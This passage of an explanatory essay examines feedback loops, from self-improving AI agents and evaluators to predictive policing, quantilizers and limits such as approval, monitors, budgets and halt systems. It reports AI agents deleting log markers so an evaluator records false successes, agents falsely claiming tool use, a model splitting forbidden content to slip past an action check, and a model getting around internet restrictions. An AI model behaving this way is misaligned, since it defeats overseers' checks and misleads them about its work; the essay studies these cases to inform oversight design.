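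The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the weights of the language model. The researchers also isolated the agents from the rest of the computer and limited the time of each run. They found no sign of malicious behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the effects of that omission worse.

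In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the loop to fix a different problem, which is that agents sometimes claim to have used a tool, such as a test program, when they haven't. Their evaluator used special markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. In some cases an agent removed the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the evaluator recorded a success that had not happened. The evaluator failed because it depended on something the agent could edit. AlphaEvolve's users can avoid this by leaving the scoring code outside the sections they mark for editing.

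Later systems have changed more parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, so an agent with a mediocre score of its own can still rank well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Why the evaluator sets the ceiling

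*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks evaluators by how much a loop can rely on them.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | a program that checks proofs | covers few kinds of task |
| Execution feedback | tests and benchmarks | wrong answers can pass |
| Learned judge | another language model's rating | only as good as the judge |
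| The model's own signals | its confidence in an answer | easiest to game |

Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was strongest where the evaluator was most reliable, though they acknowledge that this is an impression from reading the papers and not a measured law. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the two most reliable kinds of evaluator. The choice of subjects may also explain part of the pattern, because mathematics and programming have good evaluators and language models are unusually good at both.

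The survey also describes a more direct test, called the Mirror Loop. Models from three companies revised their own answers ten times without any outside check. The amount of change per revision fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. When they received a single outside check in the third round, their revisions began to change more again.

Things can get worse when the model supplies its own rewards. If training rewards the model's confident answers, it reinforces confident mistakes most of all. Similarly, when a system optimizes hard against a learned judge's score, the real quality of its answers rises at first and then falls, while the score keeps going up.

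Training in a loop can fail even with a good evaluator. Chen and colleagues report runs that trained a model to write code and rewarded it using real tests. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. The evaluator was still correct, but the training method had damaged the model. AlphaEvolve avoids this failure because it never changes its model, and it keeps earlier programs in case a later one is worse.

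Some researchers now let the evaluator improve along with the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for instance, evolves its agents and their evaluators together, because a fixed benchmark becomes too easy or stops measuring what matters. This may be necessary in the long run, but the evaluator was the one part of the loop that people could keep fixed. If it drifts in the same direction as the agents, people will not be able to detect the drift from the scores.

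### Loops that improve AI itself

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion". AlphaEvolve is a small example of self-improvement, since Gemini models wrote the code that shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

How much such a loop achieves depends on whether the gains shrink. If every round cut the remaining training time by 1 percent, 69 rounds would halve it. If the first round cut it by 1 percent and each later gain were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. We can't tell from one result which case applies, and a faster training run doesn't necessarily produce a model that is better at finding further savings.

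Chen and colleagues divide loops by how much people take part. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic evaluator guides the loop while people audit the results and decide what to use. In a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its changes without review. Nearly all the work they surveyed is of the second kind. They reserve the term "open-ended" for closed loops that can also rewrite their own criteria. By that definition, a loop like Karpathy's, whose scoring method stays fixed, is bounded even if it runs indefinitely.

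*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems in papers up to August 2026. In 31 of them, the loop worked towards a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or a known answer. The other 14 relied on a reward from an environment or on a practical outcome.

A-Evolve-Training is the most closed loop that Chen and colleagues found. Over several weeks, the system ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter language model. It chose the data and settings, started the training runs and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

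Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was setting new records while the external result stayed flat. It then began to treat a very high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is encouraging, and the opposite of what happened with the deleted markers. But the system could detect the problem only because it had a second score to compare with the first. People had also chosen the objective and the range of what it could try.

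Companies describe using similar loops, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Google reports that days of automated experiments replaced months of engineering in the Gemini speed-up. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a later use on Google's AI chips, for encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it. That loop returns only correct, high-scoring programs to the database.

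Anthropic also published an essay on recursive self-improvement in 2026. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, by May Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, while choosing which problems to work on remained the bottleneck. The share of merged code doesn't measure research speed, since people may still do the parts that take longest. The essay considers three futures, in which progress stalls, efficiency keeps compounding under human direction, or AI systems design and train their successors. Karpathy expects all the leading companies to run loops like his, in which agents test ideas on small models and promote the best to larger ones.

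Computing power may limit how fast this goes. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four AI companies to ask whether more research labour can replace computing power. It can in one of their models, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips, but not in the other, which accounts for how large the most advanced experiments have become. Both models use the same data, so the question is still open.

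Another limit is the need for outside information. Several theoretical results in the survey suggest that a system trained only on its own outputs eventually degrades. Real loops are rarely that isolated, because tests, experiments and new data keep adding information, but nobody has established how little is enough to prevent this. These results also don't limit what a bounded loop can achieve when people keep choosing its targets, which is much closer to what the companies describe.

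Better evaluators would only partly help in choosing those targets. In a benchmark called SoundnessBench, 12 leading models judged 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. A better evaluator could correct that, but it would not reveal that a loop's question is no longer worth answering, because every score in the loop only rates answers to that question. Karpathy's agent could go on lowering the same number for years after people had lost interest in the model, and by its own measure it would still be making progress.

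## Predictive policing, in which an institution closes the loop

A police department can form a loop out of shifts, maps and paperwork, whereas AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are software written to run one. Predictive policing software estimates where crimes will happen next, officers patrol those places, and the incidents they record become part of the data for the next estimate.

The best-known product came from PredPol, a US company founded in 2012 that later renamed itself Geolitica. It divides a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and calculates an expected crime rate for each square:

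λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's long-term background rate, and the sum runs over the times *tᵢ* of earlier recorded crimes in that square. Each recorded crime raises the rate by θω, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The developers borrowed this pattern from models of earthquake aftershocks. In one large US jurisdiction, the software marked the 24 highest-rated squares in each district on every shift, and officers were told to visit them between calls (Jabri 2023, *Algorithmic Policing*).

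In this loop, one forecast is the step and the crime database is the carried state. The caller is the department's routine, which produces a new map for every shift without anyone having to decide to continue the loop. The loop has no stopping rule, though a department can cancel its contract.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses how such a loop behaves in the long run. Its simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

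Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either district. If it is in A, the urn now has two red balls and one black, so the next recorded crime has a two-thirds chance of being in A. After two recorded crimes, the chance of three red balls and one black is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of one red and three black is the same, so the chance of two of each is also 1/3.

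After 98 recorded crimes, every split of the 100 balls from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is still equally likely. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It ends up within ten percentage points of the correct 50 percent only one time in five.

If the urn starts with *r* red and *b* black balls, the final share of red balls follows a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to *x*ʳ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹. Starting with more balls makes the result less random but no more accurate. In the drug-crime records from Oakland, California, that Ensign and colleagues used, the two busiest districts started with 609 and 379 incidents. If crime in the two had been equal from then on, the busier one would still have kept about 62 percent of the patrols indefinitely, matching its share of the initial records.

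### A small difference in crime

If the crime rates differ, the long-run result no longer depends on luck. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues showed that the officer will eventually go only to B, whatever the urn contained at the start. Their goal was to send police in proportion to crime, which would give B 52 percent of the visits.

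Reaching that point can take a very long time. In this urn, the red balls double ten times while the black balls double eleven times, so the ratio of red to black halves only once the black balls have multiplied about 2,000-fold. Few departments will ever record that much crime. Real software moves faster because it gives less weight to old records. When Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, and used estimated drug-crime rates for the two Oakland districts, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the district with the higher rate within 1,000 days, although the correct share was 57 percent.

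Reports from residents weaken the feedback because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district 60 percent of patrols in the long run, only three percentage points too many. That result assumes residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. In a simulation of PredPol's own algorithm, runaway feedback still seemed possible even with many reports.

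### Throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the district. Suppose A and B have equal crime, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, finding a crime on a tenth of the days in each. The records then show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department drops each record from A with 90 percent probability and each record from B with 10 percent probability, about 9 remain for each district.

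They tested this on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years of policing. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly from one run to the next. With it, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction only changes the carried state, so a department could apply it without seeing the software's code. Marking fewer squares on each map would not help in the same way, because the remaining squares would supply all the newly discovered crimes.

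The correction throws away 82 of the 100 records in this example. It also accounts only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. If they search more people per visit in A, they will find more crimes per visit, and the corrected data will still show A as the more criminal district.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac (2016), *To predict and serve?*, which compared police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was fairly even. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The algorithm only reproduced the pattern in the records,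 so this result doesn't involve a loop.

To add the loop, they assumed that officers would record 20 percent more crime in any square the algorithm targeted, and they fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the others then kept growing. Because the 20 percent was assumed, the simulation shows how the feedback would work but not how strong it is in practice.

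Some critics objected that PredPol relies on crime reports instead of arrests and doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records included reports as well as arrests, and that even perfectly representative data would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols started adding to them. The second point is right if patrols do add records. They probably add many for drug possession, which officers often discover themselves, and few for burglary, which victims usually report.

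### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that appear when people act on its predictions. Repeated retraining means choosing each new θ to minimize the average loss ℓ(*z*; θ), a measure of error, over data *z* produced under the previous model. In this theory, whether the process settles depends on three quantities.

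The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If θ changes by some amount, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε times that amount. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Joint smoothness with constant β means that a change in θ or in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most β times the size of that change.

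Strong convexity with constant γ means that the loss curves upwards enough to have one clear minimum. At any distance *d* from a point, the loss lies at least γ*d*²/2 above its tangent at that point.

Under these conditions, retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point.

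Suppose the model is a single number, the forecast of weekly incidents in one district, and the loss is the squared error. Then β and γ are both 2, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. Suppose also that police would record 10 incidents a week without extra patrols, and that each forecast incident brings enough extra patrols to record another 0.5 incidents, so ε is 0.5. A first forecast of 10 leads to 15 recorded incidents, and later forecasts approach 20, as the profit of Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company settled under repeated retraining. If each forecast incident instead adds 1.5 recorded incidents, the forecasts are 10, 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and they keep growing until the department has no more officers to send.

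The stable forecast of 20 matches the records exactly, although half of those incidents were recorded only because of the forecast. Someone who checked the software against new data would find no error. An oracle's self-fulfilling answers are hard to detect for the same reason.

Patrols can also deter crime, and retraining may then make the forecasts swing back and forth. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. In a policing version, a high forecast would bring officers who prevent all crime in a district. The next forecast would be low, the officers would leave, and crime would return. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever because the jump in the outcome violates the sensitivity condition for every ε.

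Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any of the three conditions doesn't hold. But the conditions are easier to meet if a share of the data doesn't respond to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if that share is α, the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by 1 − α. In the growing example, ε was 1.5. If half the records came from residents whose reports didn't depend on patrols, the factor would fall to 0.75 and the forecasts would settle.

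### Runaway feedback and optimization

When crime is equal in both areas, the urn model amplifies early luck and then preserves it, but it has no target. A receding-horizon controller steers its system back towards a target after a gust of wind, whereas in the urn model a chance cluster of crimes in A leads to more patrols in A. Repeating the process from the same start may end up favouring B. Nothing in the loop selects either outcome over the other, so this is runaway feedback and not optimization.

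Repeated retraining doesn't even optimize accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 2 points. Starting from a forecast of 70 percent, retraining gives 74, then 74.8, and settles at 75. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. The coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time, but the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Retraining never finds this forecast, because each round fits the existing data without considering how another forecast would have changed them. Selecting among many forecasters by their results could find it, much as copying the most accurate recommenders changed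 the simulated news readers.

The distinction is less clear when crime rates differ. The urn then always ends up sending patrols to the district where officers find more crime, and a system rewarded for every recorded crime would do the same. Researchers in reinforcement learning have used urns like this to model players who repeat actions that were rewarded. So this urn arguably maximizes recorded crime, though very slowly. But it can only move patrols between two districts, so it can't raise the count in other ways, such as by having officers stop more drivers or record offences they used to ignore.

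A department could turn the loop into a much stronger optimizer by adding an evaluator. Suppose it tries several forecasting tools every year and keeps the one that yields the most recorded arrests. One tool sends officers to streets with many burglaries, where they prevent some of the burglaries. Another sends officers to a junction where they can always catch someone committing a traffic offence. The department would keep the second tool. If suppliers then offered variations on it every year, the process would search for whatever increases arrests, with no total at which it would stop. This could happen even if no tool had arrests as its goal and nobody in the department intended the result.

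Some experimental systems have an evaluator inside the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) mentions a patrol planner that receives a reward when an officer is present at a crime and a penalty when a crime happens with no patrol there. Such a planner does choose patrols to increase its reward, and its behaviour will depend on whether "a crime" means one that happened or one that somebody recorded.

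### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, which tested an algorithm that Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop. Each day officers received a map with 20 marked squares, chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's squares had roughly twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower.

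This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. We can learn little from the trial about runaway feedback, because the two methods alternated from day to day and any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The algorithm also used only reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, where officers' discoveries matter least.

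Jabri's study comes closer to measuring the feedback. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers saw with similar ones they no longer saw. Putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares. Jabri found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose, and racial disparities grew in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime.

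The loop can therefore correct itself if patrols prevent robberies, because the next forecast for that square will be lower and the patrols will move elsewhere. But if patrols produce more traffic records and the software learns from them, the loop amplifies itself. This jurisdiction fed only serious crimes into PredPol, which probably protected it from runaway feedback. The finding also makes the example of the department that selects tools more plausible, because a forecast that prevented burglaries would lower its own count.

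Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recent crime has been densest. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight conditions, using real crime records and assuming that each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any given crime there. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average, but its patrols became more unevenly spread among neighbourhoods under all eight conditions. Patrols also became more uneven under six of the eight when hot spots policing used the past month's crimes, so the loop doesn't require sophisticated software.

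The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data covered. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it mostly moved them towards white ones. Racial bias also grew less steadily than in the urn model, and its growth sometimes slowed when the pattern of reported crime changed. The simulation left out any deterrent effect of patrols, so it may overstate how quickly the feedback builds up for serious crime.

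A forecast also does not close the loop if officers ignore it. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021) found that PredPol's actual predictions fell more often on areas with fewer white residents. But Gizmodo's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases*, from the same investigation, reports that nobody could establish whether officers had spent their free time in the predicted areas. In Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 of more than 23,000 predictions matched a crime reported later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians move to limit predictive policing after years of controversial failures*. Officials there said they had never used the forecasts to direct patrols, as Route Fifty's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports.

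### Police forces that stopped

Many departments have since given up such tools. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020 after years of local resistance, Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. According to The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers.

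The usual complaints were about bias, cost and poor predictions, more often than measured feedback. NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* notes that Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled its software in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions. The problem was in the carried state, since the records presumably gave the station as the location of those crimes.

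The Dutch police used their Crime Anticipation System for ten years. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* states that they began phasing it out on 1 December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations. The system drew on crime reports from citizens and businesses, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Antwoord op vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026), so officers' own discoveries should have had less influence on it than in the urn model. The evaluation served as a stopping rule only because people carried it out and acted on the result.

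Other forecasts are still in use. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes US Border Patrol software that searches licence-plate records for suspicious driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over. If the agency trained later versions on what officers found in those vehicles, the training data would include nothing about the drivers the software had never flagged.

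## Where limits can be placed and what each one stops

Every loop has several places where someone could set a limit, from the form of a single answer to the organization that pays for the calls to the model. Los Angeles and Santa Cruz ended their predictive policing loops by dropping the forecasts. A city that wanted to keep the forecasts could instead have discarded some of the crime records or required a new vote for each year's renewal.

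| Where the limit applies | A case it would have stopped | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | an oracle's answer that becomes a robot's program | no long answers or code | the designer of the step |
| Selection within a call | a planner that always picks the top-scoring action | weaker results | whoever runs the search |
| Carried state | the C compiler | no long projects | the owner of the scaffold |
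| Evaluator | a police department that keeps whichever tool yields the most arrests | no gains beyond the target | whoever sets the score |
| Permission for the next call | Carlini's script, running overnight | people's time | the operator or the company hosting the model |
| Total budget | the endless Game of Life | unfinished work | whoever supplies the computing power |
| The institution | PredPol's daily maps | loss of the whole service | a city council, court or legislature |

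### The form of an answer

If an oracle can only answer yes or no, its answer can't be a program that someone installs in a robot. Limiting the Lag systems to one new symbol per call would also have kept them from being universal computers.

Designers can use ordinary code to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, much as Linux rejects eBPF programs that fail the verifier. But a translator or coding agent with only 32 permitted answers would be useless, and even short answers can add up to a long message over many calls.

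Checks on single actions have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. When an automatic check blocked one of its actions, the model split the forbidden content into parts so the check no longer recognized it. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

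OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but monitoring is harder than checking a format because it requires inferring what a sequence of actions is leading to.

### Quantilizers

Another kind of limit allows long answers but restricts how hard a call may search for a high-scoring one. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem of unrestricted search with a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

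A quantilizer takes a base distribution of options, such as the trades that human traders make, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple.

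Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof, following Taylor, that

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

The quantilizer keeps only a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability and scales it up to 1, which multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative and which the score may ignore completely. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*:

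Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*)

If one human trade in a million causes a crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes a crash in at most one trade in 100,000. To use this guarantee, designers need to know how harmful the base distribution is on average and how much risk they can accept, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to find out either.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a program trained to maximize the score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the score-maximizing programs at all three tasks. But only one setting, *q* = 0.01 in a task with a hopping robot, was substantially better than imitating the human players. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.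 The guarantee covers only harms that the score leaves out. Carey shows that a quantilizer may no longer be the safest choice if the score can also leave out large benefits.

### From a factor of ten to ten billion

The guarantee applies to one call. Suppose a quantilizer makes *n* trades, one per call, and their harms add up. If a human trade has an expected harm of *h*, each of the quantilizer's trades has an expected harm of at most *h*/*q*, so the total is at most *nh*/*q*. This limit grows in proportion to the number of calls, but it is always 1/*q* times the expected harm of the same number of human trades.

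Harm that requires a particular combination of calls can grow much faster. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The quantilizer can multiply each of these by up to 1/*q*, so over *k* calls

Q(*a*₁, …, *aₖ*) ≤ D(*a*₁, …, *aₖ*)/*qᵏ*

With *q* = 0.1 and ten calls, the factor is 10¹⁰, or 10 billion. A quantilizer can reach this bound. Suppose the market crashes only if ten trades in a row come from the top tenth of the ranking. Ten random draws from the base distribution would cause a crash once in 10 billion attempts, but the quantilizer causes one every time because it always picks from the top tenth.

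One remedy is to apply the limit to a whole plan instead of each step. If the quantilizer picks once from the top tenth of complete ten-trade plans, the factor is 10 for the entire plan. Carey's experiments did roughly this by ranking whole games rather than single moves. The drawback is that the quantilizer will hardly ever pick a plan with ten excellent steps, because such plans are extremely rare in the base distribution.

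Designers could also make each call less selective. To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten calls, each call would have to choose from the top 79 percent of options. Over the 2,000 sessions of the compiler project, each session could exclude only the worst 0.12 percent, so it would do almost no optimization.

Researchers have extended quantilizers to repeated decisions, but under assumptions that exclude some of the worst cases. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes a version for repeated games that assumes the costs of separate rounds are independent, which seems to exclude harms that need coordination between rounds. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) excludes irreversible harm because, according to Carey, it analysed ergodic problems, meaning roughly that an agent can always get back to any situation.

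The limit is also hard to enforce from inside the model. In the discussion of *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, a commenter recommends generating *N* actions and taking the best as a simpler method that is almost as good. Any user can do this from outside the model. If a company builds a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 into its model, a user who requests ten answers and keeps the best can add another factor of ten in selection.

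### Memory and the score

Limits on carried state can be very effective, but they make long projects nearly impossible. AlphaEvolve, for example, got poor results without its database. The owner of a scaffold can delete files or empty a database, but cannot undo the effects that earlier calls have had on the world. In the trading example, erasing the program's memory after every trade would not prevent the crash, because the market has already absorbed the earlier trades. Context swapping, which hands each learner's situation to another, would need several separate markets.

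A designer who wants to keep the memory can change the evaluator instead. The toy loop that always picks bigger numbers would gain nothing by going past 1,000 if every higher number scored the same as 1,000. A department choosing among forecasting tools could check only whether burglaries have fallen by a tenth. Once several tools met that target, the department would have no reason to prefer the most aggressive one.

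Stopping at the target gives up whatever the loop would have found beyond it. It also requires a target that the loop can reach with certainty. If the score is the *probability* that burglaries have fallen by a tenth, a department can always collect more data or send more officers to raise that probability from 99 percent to 99.9. The loop must also be unable to interfere with the evaluator, as shown by the agents that deleted the markers in their own logs.

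### Two minutes for each of 2,000 sessions

Requiring a person to approve every call seems the most natural limit, and Carlini's script removed it. Approving each of the 2,000 sessions, at two minutes apiece, would have taken about 67 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have added around $6,700 to a project that cost just under $20,000.

Waiting for a reviewer would have delayed the project more than the reviewing itself, because the containers ran day and night. With a reviewer present eight hours a day, five days a week, each container could have started about three sessions per working day instead of nine a day, and the two-week project would have taken around eight weeks.

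In two minutes, a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute can read about 1 percent of what the model wrote in an average session. Reading all 140 million output tokens would take about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. The reviewer would therefore have to judge a summary or the changes to the code, and might approve every step without influencing the result, like the person who clicks through the PowerPoint machine.

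Approval is more useful if people save it for points where they have something to decide. The operator could spend an hour examining the compiler after every 100 sessions, which takes only 20 hours in total. But a problem could then continue for up to 100 sessions before anyone looks.

Monitoring alerts also need a rule for when nobody responds. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if nobody has cleared a monitoring alert within 30 minutes. Under such a rule, a busy or sleeping reviewer causes a delay instead of an unsupervised run. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

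### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

Under a halt order, by contrast, calls continue until someone stops them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central system for the company's research computers that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of the decision to halt it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system itself fails.

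The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that OpenAI's halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store the result of each permission check for a short time. In effect, every job needs a permission that soon expires, so the system is closer to an approval requirement than to an emergency brake, although no person has to renew the permission.

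The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the job. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got past a restriction on its internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran on for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. The new system would have removed most of the delay after the decision, but not the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop the job.

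A large loop can also produce a lot of output in the 35 seconds before a halt takes effect. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, they would produce 35 million tokens in that time, a quarter of the output used to build the C compiler. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

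### Paying for every call

The Ethereum blockchain uses a cumulative limit in place of a verifier. Its programs may contain endless loops, and nobody checks in advance whether they stop. Each instruction has a price in units called gas, such as 3 units for an addition. Whoever sends the transaction that starts a program sets a gas limit and pays for the gas used. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes the program's changes, but the sender still pays.

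Since December 2025, Ethereum has limited each transaction to about 16.8 million units of gas, enough for roughly 5.6 million additions. It also limits the total gas in each block, a batch of transactions that the network adds every 12 seconds. An Ethereum program can't set a timer for itself as an eBPF program can. Because the network stores the grid, the Game of Life could still continue from one transaction to the next, but someone would have to pay for every round.

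Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for each step of computation, but gas doesn't limit a loop's total computation. The loop can run for as long as someone is willing to pay, and some loops earn enough to cover their own fees. Many Ethereum programs reward whoever calls them at the right moment, so strangers run software that does this for profit. Gas therefore ends loops that nobody values enough to fund, but it is a weak defence against an optimizer that makes money.

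A fixed budget ends the loop, and agent products offer several kinds. Anthropic's page for the Ralph Loop plugin shows an example with a maximum of ten rounds, and the user can cancel earlier with one command. A script that starts Claude Code can also set a maximum number of turns or a maximum spend in dollars. These limits apply to one session, though. If Carlini had set a limit of $20 per session, most sessions would have stayed below it, since the average was about $10. Each new session would have had its own $20, so the project could still have cost thousands of dollars. The cap has to be in the script or the customer's account to limit the whole loop.

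Even a cap on the whole loop limits only how much the loop does. If designers use a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and accept at most a thousandfold increase in coordinated harm, they can allow only three calls, which is far too few for most projects. A budget large enough to build a compiler therefore can't provide the same kind of guarantee. A dollar budget also allows more work as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, $20,000 pays for 4,000 sessions instead of 2,000.

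Companies that host models are well placed to enforce a budget because they count every token for billing. A customer could get around the budget by splitting a loop across several accounts or companies. OpenAI says its misuse investigations combine information from several accounts, which would help with loops split across accounts but not across companies.

### Whom the laws bind

The organization that runs a loop can also restrict itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that such policies commonly include conditions under which the company would halt development. OpenAI has also begun letting four outside organizations examine its safeguards from within, according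 to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But a company can change its own rules when they become burdensome.

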